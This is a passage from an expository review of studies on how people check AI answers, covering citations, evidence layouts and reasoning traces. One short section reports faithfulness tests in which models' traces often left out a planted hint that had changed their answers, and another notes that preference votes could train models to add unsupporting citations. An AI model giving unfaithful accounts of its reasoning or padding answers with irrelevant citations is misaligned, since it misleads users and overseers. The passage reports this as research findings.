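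The bottom row matters most in practice because language models usually supply supporting details without being asked. In that row, people accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers, almost the same share as when they saw the answer alone. So the sources roughly offset the extra overreliance that came with the explanation.

Whether an interface should leave out the explanation depends on how often the system is wrong. If the rates in the table held for other systems, a system would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time for sources alone to give higher accuracy than sources with an explanation. For a system that is wrong 10% of the time, accuracy would be about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both, though users would still accept more of the wrong answers when shown both.

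Even in the best condition, participants got only 31.8% of the questions right when Theta was wrong. This is partly because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. With two options, that means most people's own guess was wrong, which would explain why participants who saw the answer alone agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues did not record participants' own answers before showing them Theta's response, so their figures count people who already agreed with Theta as relying on it, and the differences between conditions are more informative than the percentages themselves.

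Some participants could have caught the error without opening any sources. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, a claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil came with population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of these inconsistent responses, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. The inconsistencies arose naturally in three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

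### What happened when people clicked

Participants opened at least one source in only 22% to 28% of the responses that included sources, depending on the condition. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one on all four occasions.

When Theta was wrong, accuracy was 37.0% among participants who opened a source and 24.2% among those who didn't. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants chose whether to open a source, so the more careful ones may have been more likely both to open one and to answer correctly. They also took longer when they opened a source, averaging 2.11 minutes per question compared with 1.08 minutes when they didn't.

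Reading the sources may account for only part of the improvement. When Theta was wrong, accuracy was 19.5% for people who were shown no sources and 24.2% for people who were shown sources but did not click them. That gap could be due to chance or to differences between the people who clicked and those who did not.

More surprisingly, almost two thirds of the people who opened a source for a wrong answer still got the question wrong. This may be because the sources were whole web pages. For the Brazil question, they included a general reference page about Brazil and a page of population figures for South America. To catch the error, a participant had to find two numbers on separate pages or in a long table and divide one by the other.

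### Why the results seem to conflict

The findings differ mainly because the experiments measured different things. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to wrong answers without an explanation raised the average rating of the response's justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and participants' confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. It also cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 47.1%. But agreement on the same responses fell by ten points. From the ratings alone, Kim and colleagues would have reached much the same conclusion as Ding and colleagues.

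Confidence rose partly because some participants had read a source and were confident in rejecting the wrong answer. The high justification ratings are harder to explain that way, because people who opened a source for a wrong answer rated its justification lower than people who didn't (4.08 compared with 4.87). The high ratings therefore came mostly from people who had seen that there were sources but had not read them.

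Source quality differed too. Kim and colleagues took their sources from Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, and found that all of them were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate. A participant with a wrong answer could therefore usually find evidence against it by clicking a source, as the buyer can with the audit claim. The random citations in the first experiment gave readers nothing to check the answer against.

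Everyday systems offer no such guarantee, and many citations failed the fact check in the tests of commercial models described earlier. Even a source that supports the claim can be of poor quality. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI search linked to fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search did.

Kim and colleagues expect that junk sources and broken links would not reduce overreliance, and could increase it by making the response look more trustworthy. That seems likely given the trust ratings, but none of the three experiments tested it. Li and Aral varied the quality of the references but didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues measured acceptance only with good sources. An experiment would need to combine wrong answers with bad sources to settle the question, and a buyer could easily encounter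 both together at work.

### How often people open sources in everyday use

People probably check more in a study than they do at home. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, and participants clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of their visits to those pages.

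| Study | Setting | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, preliminary study | 16 people thinking aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT | Opening a source | 63.8% of tasks with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | 308 people online, each with set questions | Opening at least one of three sources | 25.8% of responses with sources |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people online who asked their own questions and saw citations | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
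| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday Google searches by a panel of US adults | Clicking one of the first three cited sources | About 1% of visits |

The rate falls as the setting becomes more natural, although the studies also differ in other ways. Hovering over a number takes less effort than opening a page, and it reveals only an address. In the preliminary study, the researchers watched the participants and, in half of the tasks, had encouraged them to try follow-up prompts, including requests for sources.

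The 1% figure should be read with care because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three cited links, and on a phone the overview may show none until the user asks for more. They also collected the search pages in April, a few weeks after the searches, so some panellists may have seen a different overview or none. Most importantly, nobody knows how many of the searches needed checking. Someone looking up a museum's opening hours has less reason to open the source than a buyer who has to approve a supplier.

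People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when an overview was present, in 8% of visits compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with an overview and 16% of the others. These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the type of query and for differences between people. However, the data are observational, and Google may show overviews for the kinds of question that a short answer settles.

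Everyday answers also tend to have more sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 responses from four AI search engines on politics, health and the environment. Those with citations in the text had nine on average, three times as many as Theta's answers. If opening a source takes about a minute, as it seemed to in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a reader would need around nine minutes to check one answer in full.

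Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking. Ding and colleagues found that people were more likely to inspect the citations of answers they trusted less. They interpret this through the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which we monitor people less when we trust them. The correlation could also arise because inspecting a citation creates doubt, though seeing a random citation did not lower people's trust in the answers that followed. In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, people who trusted the AI's answers more clicked more but spent less time on the results. Some of those clicks may have come from interest in the topic rather than doubt about the answer, so a company that counts all clicks on its links as verification may overestimate how much checking people do.

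### Whether people prefer answers with more citations

People also seem to prefer answers with citations. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues ran a public website where users put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better response. They collected about 12,000 votes between March and May 2025, then estimated how strongly each feature of a response was associated with winning.

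Responses with more citations tended to win. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, compared with 0.334 for length. To see whether it mattered what the citations said, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

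Users favored responses with irrelevant citations almost as much as those with good ones. This is a correlation, however, and the systems that cite more also tend to retrieve more material, which may have improved their answers in ways the analysis didn't capture. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found the same preference for more citations in its full dataset, but the preference was not significant in conversations where both responses cited news. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the news sources made a significant difference.

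Experts behave differently, at least when they can read the sources. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform on which researchers judge answers about scientific literature, found a weaker pull towards heavily cited answers and a clear preference for citations that supported the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of its comparisons and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity as entropy:

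Citation diversity = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source, and the sum runs over all its sources. Eight citations to the same paper score 0, and eight citations to eight different papers score 3. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in diversity between two answers raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in citation count lowered it by 3.5 points. So the researchers slightly preferred a wider range of sources but disliked extra citations once Hou and colleagues had accounted for that range. A much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators showed preferences in the same direction. Those annotators also marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list.

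Developers use such votes to train and rank models, so these preferences can affect what the next models produce. Training on votes like those in Search Arena could teach a model to add citations whether or not they support the text. Some developers use language models as judges instead of people, but this may not solve the problem. Hou and colleagues tested four such judges that could see the citations but not open the sources. With these judges, a standard deviation of extra diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points, about three to four times as much as with the researchers.

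## Putting the evidence next to the claim

To check a claim through an external link, a reader has to open the page, find the right passage and return to the answer. Some designers have therefore moved the evidence closer to the claim, so that a buyer can compare the two on one screen.

### Ways to show the evidence

The table describes what a buyer would see for the audit claim in six common layouts, and what would be left to do.

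| Layout | What the buyer sees | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| External link | A number or web address after the claim | Open the notice and find the relevant line |
| Hover card | The notice's title, website and a snippet, while the pointer is on the number | Point at each number, and open the notice if the snippet isn't enough |
| Side panel | The same details, always visible beside the answer | Open the notice if the snippet isn't enough |
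| Quoted excerpt | The line about the postponement, under the claim | Decide whether the line supports the claim, and whether the quotation is genuine and complete |
| Highlighted passage | The notice, open at the right place with the line marked | Read the line and the text around it |
| Claim-by-claim card | The audit claim on its own card with a matching passage | Decide whether the match is right |

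*Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) describes layouts by two properties. Visibility is whether source details appear without any action from the user, and accessibility is how close they are to the citation in the text. A hover card is accessible but hidden until the user points at it. A list at the foot of the answer is visible but further from the citation. A side panel whose cards line up with the citations is both visible and accessible.

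Excerpts are quick to check, but a model that writes its own quotations can invent them. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), creative professionals developed climate stories with an assistant that quoted from 162 documents, and software compared each quotation with the documents. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 did not match well. Xu and colleagues checked those by hand and confirmed that 79 were wrong: 37 were fabricated, 36 were attributed to the wrong source and six were paraphrased. A program can avoid these errors by copying the passage from the stored document.

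Even a genuine excerpt can mislead. Suppose the auditor wrote in the notice that the supplier had passed a paperwork review and that the site audit was postponed. An excerpt with only the first half would seem to confirm the audit claim, and the buyer would have little reason to open the notice.

### When a check is worth the time

As Martin-Boyle and colleagues note, researchers have framed the choice between quick and careful thinking as a matter of costs and benefits. For a single claim, a check pays when:

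(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss from accepting it) > cost of checking

Suppose the certificate claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check would find the error 80% of the time, and accepting a wrong claim would create 200 minutes of extra work. On average, a check would prevent 0.02 × 0.8 × 200 = 3.2 minutes of that work, so a buyer who wants to save time would do a two-minute check but skip a five-minute one. A layout that shortens the check from five minutes to two could therefore lead the buyer to check the claim, even if the buyer's opinion of the assistant stays the same.

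Layout can also affect the chance of finding the error. If the buyer's check worked only 37% of the time, as it did when Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source for a wrong answer, the gain would fall to about 1.5 minutes, and even the two-minute check would take longer than it saved. A highlighted passage might help by directing the buyer to the relevant line.

However, people act on what they believe these numbers to be. A neat panel of sources might persuade the buyer that the chance of error is 1%, which would halve the gain to 1.6 minutes. The panel would then make checking quicker but also make it look unnecessary. The buyer may also not bear the loss, if the company pays for a bad supplier and the buyer only has to meet the deadline. The inequality also leaves out the time it takes to correct an error once someone has found it, which can be much longer than the check.

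### Evidence documents inside the task

People open evidence when it is close at hand, at least in an experiment where their task is to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the screen showed a verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage, and two boxes that participants could open to see the documents the system had used. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

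Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, which used external links, most people never opened a source. Warren and colleagues suggest that embedding the documents reduced the effort of opening them. They add that the explanations referred to the documents, and that fact-checking may have felt more serious than answering general questions.

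The task probably contributed too. Participants had nothing else to do with the five minutes, whereas a buyer might have another twenty suppliers to review.

The researchers also varied the explanation. One group saw an explanation of the verdict that quoted or summarised the evidence. Another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed with the claim or conflicted with it. The remaining participants saw only a restatement of the system's verdict and certainty.

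| Group | Opened every document | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People who saw an explanation opened fewer documents, but the groups did not detectably differ in how they used the verdicts. If "do more research" counts as rejecting the verdict, appropriate reliance was between 68% and 70% in all three groups. That count is a little strict, because doing more research can be sensible when a correct verdict is shown with a certainty of 31%.

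The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without measurable harm. But the explanations in Kim and colleagues' study made people accept more wrong answers, perhaps because they didn't refer to documents that participants could open beside them. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of explanation.

The effect of the documents is harder to judge because every group had them. Participants used 36% of the wrong verdicts overall, about half the rate at which Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with wrong answers. But these participants also saw a certainty score and could put off the decision without penalty, and Kim and colleagues' questions were unusually hard.

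Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of publishers wouldn't affect the results, but participants wanted the names. Some tried to guess the source from the format and language, and some treated statistics as a sign of quality. An interface that copies excerpts into a panel should therefore keep the source's name and date with each one.

Participants who trusted the system more said they used the evidence less often (correlation −0.29). The reported correlation between trust and acceptance of the verdicts is hard to interpret. It is positive across all participants (0.43) but negative within each of the three groups, which is odd because the groups did not differ detectably in trust.

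### Layouts with few sources and with many

He and Liu compared four layouts for displaying sources in a less artificial task. Each of the 372 participants saw one layout while writing a short essay with help from a Perplexity model that cited web pages. The essay was on a policy question, such as whether the US should permit gene editing that future generations would inherit. Participants had to send at least four messages and cite at least four sources.

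| Layout | Sources opened per person | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|
| List hidden behind a button | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Side panel aligned with the citations | 2.6 | 52 seconds |
| List at the foot of each response | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Hover card | 1.2 | 23 seconds |

People opened the most sources in the layout that hid the list, where they had to click to see much at all. Opening a source isn't the same as checking it, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that people check less when checking takes more effort. A hover card shows the title, the website and a snippet, which may have been all that participants needed to choose something to cite. The snippets may have saved people time or encouraged them to settle for less evidence, but we can't tell which from the click counts.

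Even the longest reading time is short, since the model showed each participant about 26 citations. He and Liu also had a language model score the essays for critical thinking, including how well they combined sources. With few citations, people who had the side panel scored lower than people who had the hidden list. This deficit started at 0.36 points and shrank by about 0.02 points per citation, so the two layouts would break even at around 18 citations, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from about 14 to 24. He and Liu suggest that the panel served as an external memory, which helps more when there are more sources to keep track of.

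That is plausible, but the researchers did not control the number of citations. The number depended partly on what participants asked and how long they continued, so more engaged participants may have received more citations and also written better essays. The essays averaged only about 125 words. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone noticed a false claim, so a higher score doesn't mean that a participant would have caught the postponed audit.

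Layout had no detectable effect on trust. He and Liu conclude that designers have a "safety zone" in which they can add friction without losing users' trust or satisfaction. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. Participants also rated the side panel as less useful when there were few citations.

### The PaperTrail experiment

PaperTrail's cards match the answer to its sources claim by claim, rather than just listing the sources. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the interface with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA centres. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, with a suggested time of around 20 minutes per draft. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against critical reviewers. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers as they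 worked.

Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other, in random order. The simpler interface also put evidence next to the answer. When they clicked a highlighted sentence, the source text appeared word for word in a side panel. The experiment therefore compared claim cards with quoted passages, and it can't show whether either is better than a plain link.

| Measure | Quoted passages | PaperTrail | *p* |
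|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |
| Clicks on evidence features | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |

Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the interface had no effect. The drops in trust and usability were significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call the increase in clicks "marginally significant", but its *p* value of 0.137 is well above that threshold. They also warn that the extra clicks could come from confusion as easily as from careful checking.

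Several participants found the cards cluttered on a laptop screen, where they could read only a line or two at a time. The analysis excluded another 12 people who finished the study. Some had rushed or typed gibberish, but others had not engaged with the information because the system was too slow. The results may therefore understate how much delays interfere with checking.

### What the reliance score misses

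The score measures how much of the original draft survived the participant's editing. It uses the Levenshtein distance, which here is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

Reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ number of words in the longer text)

Before counting, the software reduces words to their basic forms and removes common ones such as "the", but keeps negations. A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing the software counts, and lower scores mean more rewriting.

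Suppose a draft has 180 words after this preparation and includes the statement that the supplier has passed its audit. A participant who discovers the postponement and inserts "not" makes one edit, so the score is 1 − 1/181, or about 0.99. This participant appears to have relied on the draft almost completely, despite correcting its most important error. A participant who replaces half of the words with synonyms without checking anything scores 0.5.

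A participant who checks every claim, finds them all correct and leaves the draft unchanged scores 1, the same as a participant who never read it. At least one participant made no edits but asked the chatbot several questions to test its accuracy. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the measure mixes different behaviours, and nobody rated the quality of the edited texts, so it is unknown whether PaperTrail users removed more errors.

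In addition, the reliance score was based on the draft in the editor, which had no cards. The cards annotated only the chatbot's answers, and the trust questions were about the model that gave those answers. A participant who saw that an answer had left out an important claim still had to work out whether the draft had the same problem and, if so, rewrite it.

### Why lower trust did not change the editing

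The experiment may have been too small to detect a change. With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model more also edited less, with a correlation of 0.57. If trust caused all of that relationship, a drop of 0.54 points in trust would lower reliance by only about 0.05. Assuming that each person's two scores were unrelated, the spread of the scores suggests a margin of error of roughly ±0.15, which is too wide to detect a drop that small.

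Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations, and their data allow rough tests of some. One is that learning an unfamiliar interface took attention away from editing. The lower usability score fits this, but participants reported almost identical mental workload with both interfaces, so the evidence is weak.

People may have trusted PaperTrail to warn them about problems, even as they trusted the language model less, and left the draft alone because they saw no warning about it. This would probably have made them more confident in the final text, but confidence was slightly lower with PaperTrail. The experiment didn't separately measure trust in the interface, so its results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

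Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that PaperTrail raised some people's trust and lowered others', and that the opposite effects on editing cancelled out. Reliance scores did vary more with PaperTrail. But if trust was driving the editing, people with more trust should still have edited less, and that correlation almost disappeared with PaperTrail (0.06). The correlations are imprecise with 26 people, and the researchers calculated 66 for each interface, so they are weak evidence.

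Time pressure is a better-supported explanation. More than half of the participants mentioned it, and one said the short deadline made them rely on the AI more and check less. PaperTrail's 90-second wait would use up nearly half of the 3.2-minute gain in the certificate example, although answers to prepared questions were instant. But the researchers gave the same time guidance for both interfaces and did not test whether people with more time would act on their doubts.

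A lack of incentives could also explain this. The participants were unpaid volunteers working on unfamiliar papers, and they got no feedback on whether their edits improved the text. One felt that the AI's information was "close enough to complete the task at hand". In the inequality, the loss from leaving an error in the draft was close to zero, so even an easy check had little benefit. Researchers preparing a paper under their own names might behave quite differently.

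The broadest explanation, which this experiment did not test, is that people rely on quick, intuitive thinking even when they know they should deliberate. It could be true, but it would fit almost any experiment in which behaviour stayed the same.

Trust can also rise. Xu and colleagues used nearly the same trust questionnaire, and also had 26 people complete two 20-minute tasks with different interfaces. One interface displayed quotations as plain text. The other used coloured underlines to show how well each quotation matched its source, and clicking a quotation opened the document at the quoted passage. Trust rose from 4.58 with the first interface to 5.11 with the second.

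The difference may come from what the displays reported. Almost all of the quotations matched their sources well and had green underlines, while PaperTrail listed omitted claims on red cards. If people were responding to this good or bad news about the output, then the effect on trust of putting evidence next to a claim depends on what the evidence shows. This is only a guess, because the two groups also differed in profession and task.

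Xu and colleagues also report that people moved the pointer over citations six times as often in the new interface, an average of 21.4 times compared with 3.5 in the plain one. But 525 of the 555 hovers in the new interface were on the coloured underlines, which the plain interface did not have. Participants opened an average of 2.6 source documents in the new interface and 1.8 in the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance.

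### Showing what the assistant did not retrieve

Evidence placed beside a claim can't help much when the assistant has overlooked the right document. In *VizCopilot*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried adding a map of every file available to a workplace chatbot. The map shows each file as a dot, grouped by topic. When a user asks a question, the dots for the retrieved files light up, showing which files the chatbot used and which it passed over. The user can then open a file, or drag a group of files into the chat to change what the chatbot works from.

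If the recall register was on the buyer's map but the assistant had not retrieved it, its dot would stay unlit. If the register was not among the files, the buyer would have to notice on their own that it was missing.

Fourteen people tried the map on about 10,000 emails, files and other records from a fictitious company. When someone asked for everything about marketing and the marketing topic did not light up, they could tell something was wrong. The chatbot also treated employees with the same name as one person, and ten of the 14 participants spotted this by looking at the files. There is no matching count for the ordinary chat interface. Everyone used that interface first, so some may have been better prepared to notice the error by the time they saw the map.

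Participants still wanted more help once they had opened a file. The map offered AI-written summaries of each topic, but some people distrusted them, and one would have preferred the system to point to the exact file that answered the question. People also tended to check less when a request felt simple, though Lee and colleagues say that feeling is often mistaken. For example, "Who is Liam Johnson?" looks simple, but it was one of the questions that led the chatbot to merge different employees into one.

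## Showing the model's reasoning

A buyer who has the auditor's notice open beside the audit claim can see that the two disagree, but not how the assistant came to contradict its own source. Many assistants offer to show this with a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before or alongside its answer. An invented trace for the audit claim might read:

> The auditor has published a notice about the 2025 audit. Auditors usually publish notices once an audit is finished. The supplier's certificate is still valid, so the supplier can't have failed. The supplier passed its 2025 audit.

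A careful buyer would see that the second step is a guess and open the notice, while a hurried one might just be reassured that the assistant had thought about it. Experiments have found evidence of both reactions.

### Raw traces and summaries

Developers train models to write out intermediate steps because this improves the answers, not because the steps are meant for readers. The text can be very long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for one small reasoning model on maths questions.

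Most users see a shortened version of the model's reasoning trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary, whereas DeepSeek-R1 shows the full text. A full trace includes false starts, abandoned approaches and repeated checks. In two of the three DeepSeek-R1 traces that Felder and colleagues used, rechecking and revision took up 65% and 88% of the steps. A summary that keeps only the path to the answer removes hesitations that might have warned a reader who is checking it. A summary can also misstate the trace.

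An evidence chain connects the audit claim to words that the auditor wrote. Either version of the trace connects it only to more words from the assistant, which may repeat the answer's misreading of the notice. The trace therefore provides no independent support, and a step such as "the notice confirms the audit" is one more claim to check. However, readers can check some steps without a source, such as a sum or whether a conclusion follows from earlier steps.

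### Faithfulness

A trace is faithful if the displayed steps are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours one option. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier evaluations found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates apply to planted hints in exam questions, and a trace that acknowledges a hint could be unfaithful in other ways.

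A trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and this matters more when the trace looks good than when it looks bad. If the buyer finds a guess in the middle of the argument, the argument is poor whether or not the model used it to reach the answer. But even when every step looks sound, the model may have reached the answer another way.

### When people know something the AI does not

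The buyer may know something the assistant does not, for example that the supplier mentioned the postponement on the phone. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how showing an AI's reasoning affects people's use of such knowledge. They asked 752 people on a recruitment website to act as hiring managers and decide which of 40 invented candidates to hire.

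Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5. In the first phase, with 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both saw scores for education and experience. In the second phase, with 20 more candidates, the participants also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not see it. This score was the most important because the formula that determined the right answers gave personality fit a weight of 1.5, experience 1.2 and education 1.

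Participants studied ten past hiring decisions to learn what mattered. Then, for each candidate, they made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned a small bonus for every correct decision but got no feedback between rounds. One group saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. The other two groups watched reasoning appear word by word, one paragraph for the brief group and several for the extensive group.

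| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from first to second phase | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Once participants had the extra score, every group agreed with the AI less and made better decisions. But agreement fell less and accuracy improved less in the groups that saw the AI's reasoning, even though everyone had committed to a decision before seeing the recommendation. The length of the reasoning had no detectable effect on agreement.

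"Crowds out" is a strong term for this effect, since the group with extensive reasoning still got about four fifths of the gain. Some of the shortfall may also come from higher accuracy in the first phase, which left less room for improvement. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning improved accuracy modestly in that phase, when deferring to the AI was sensible. However, agreement with the AI was only 2 points higher with extensive reasoning. If the extra agreement was all that changed, it explains at most 2 points of the 3.2-point shortfall, and accuracy in the second phase was at least 1.2 points lower than without reasoning. That loss is small but could still matter in a consequential decision.

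"Trust" in the title refers to agreement with the AI's recommendations, which is closer to reliance, although it also counts prior agreement.

Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before showing it to participants. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, told as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read text that looked like deliberation but had most of the doubts removed. The researchers wanted to imitate the shortened reasoning in commercial products, so the result probably applies best to tidy summaries of that kind. A raw trace with several reversals might persuade people less.

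### Errors planted in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) planted errors to test whether people notice a bad step in the reasoning, which the hiring experiment did not test. Each of the 800 US crowdworkers saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a chain of reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in the dataset the situations came from, and half did not.

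The researchers left some chains clean and planted one of three errors in each of the others. In a trace for the audit claim, these errors might look like this:

- An omission skips a necessary step. The trace goes from "there is a notice about the audit" to "the supplier passed" without asking whether the audit took place.
- A contradiction conflicts with another part of the reasoning. The trace mentions the postponement and then treats the audit as finished.
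- A hallucination adds a detail that the input doesn't contain, such as a site visit in March.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning chain | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
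| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught about two thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but well under half of the omissions. A contradiction or an invented detail is visible in the text, whereas readers have to supply a missing step themselves. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Omissions were also the most common error in six models' reasoning when no errors had been planted, according to GPT-5.2's classifications.

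People probably detect fewer errors in everyday use than these figures suggest. Participants knew there might be an error because they were asked whether there was one, and they could answer "yes" without saying where it was. A buyer using an assistant at work isn't asked whether its reasoning contains a mistake.

Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) and less strongly, in the negative direction, with reporting an error (−0.45). When the reasoning was clean, average trust was 4.45 if the verdict matched the dataset's label and 1.97 if it did not. When the reasoning contained a hallucination but the verdict matched, average trust was 3.02. On average, then, people trusted the system more when its reasoning was flawed but they probably agreed with its verdict than when its reasoning was clean but they probably disagreed.

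Participants also reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, but they seem to have become readier to complain without getting much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. They flagged 82% of contradictions when the verdict was wrong and 55% when it was correct, but false alarms on clean chains were also higher with a wrong verdict, at 27% compared with 4%. Subtracting the false alarms leaves almost the same result for both, 55 points with a wrong verdict and 51 with a correct one. Some "clean" chains with a wrong verdict may, however, have contained a weak step, in which case the complaints about them were fair.

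Moral judgements may exaggerate the link between agreement and trust, because participants had no document to consult and naturally judged the system by their own opinions. The buyer can open the notice, but a buyer who already wants to approve the supplier has a similar reason to read the trace generously.

### Making a trace easier to follow

If readers miss errors because traces are long and unstructured, a better layout might help. ReTrace uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide a DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and rechecking it. Gemini also writes a summary of each phase. One view shows the phases as blocks that expand when the user clicks them, and another arranges them along a timeline. Users can still read the original text.

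Felder and colleagues compared the two views with the raw text in a study of 18 people from a university, 11 of them in computer science or engineering. Each participant worked through traces for a reading question, a sum and a logic puzzle, each shown in a different format.

Participants described the model's strategy better with the structured views, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1.0 with the raw text. On a standard workload questionnaire, where lower is better, the median was 12.5 for the blocks, 15 for the timeline and 20.5 for the raw text. Only the difference between the blocks and the raw text was statistically significant. Task times did not differ detectably.

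In one comprehension task, participants estimated what share of the trace the model had spent on checking. Their median error fell from 14.6 percentage points with the raw text to 0.3 with either view, but both views displayed that share, so participants only had to read it off the screen. In another task, they had to find the step at which the model became confident, and 13 succeeded with the blocks, 11 with the raw text and 8 with the timeline.

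Nearly everyone judged correctly whether the answers were right. The figures were 17 of 18 with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. These results reveal little about error detection because the problems were so easy. In the sum, for example, readers had to find how many clips someone sold in total after selling 48 in April and half as many in May, which they could do without the trace. A new layout can hardly improve on 17 out of 18. The researchers also used the traces as DeepSeek-R1 produced them, with no planted errors. Readers' ability to describe a strategy doesn't show that they can judge it, since a person can accurately summarise a bad argument.

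In a later experiment, Schröppel (2026, *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*) had a model divide its solutions to school-level maths problems into self-contained steps. Each step stated its goal, premises and result, and users could click to see which earlier steps it depended on. Eighty people recruited online each judged four solutions, two right and two wrong. About half saw the new format and the rest saw ordinary step-by-step text.

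People rated the new format higher than ordinary text for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly with the new format and 68% with ordinary text, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 37 people with the new format, 13 caught at least one of the two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. That difference is just short of significant on a simple test, but there is no sign that the new format helped people catch errors. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, because the self-contained steps made the solutions about three times as long.

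### Finding a bad step or accepting the argument

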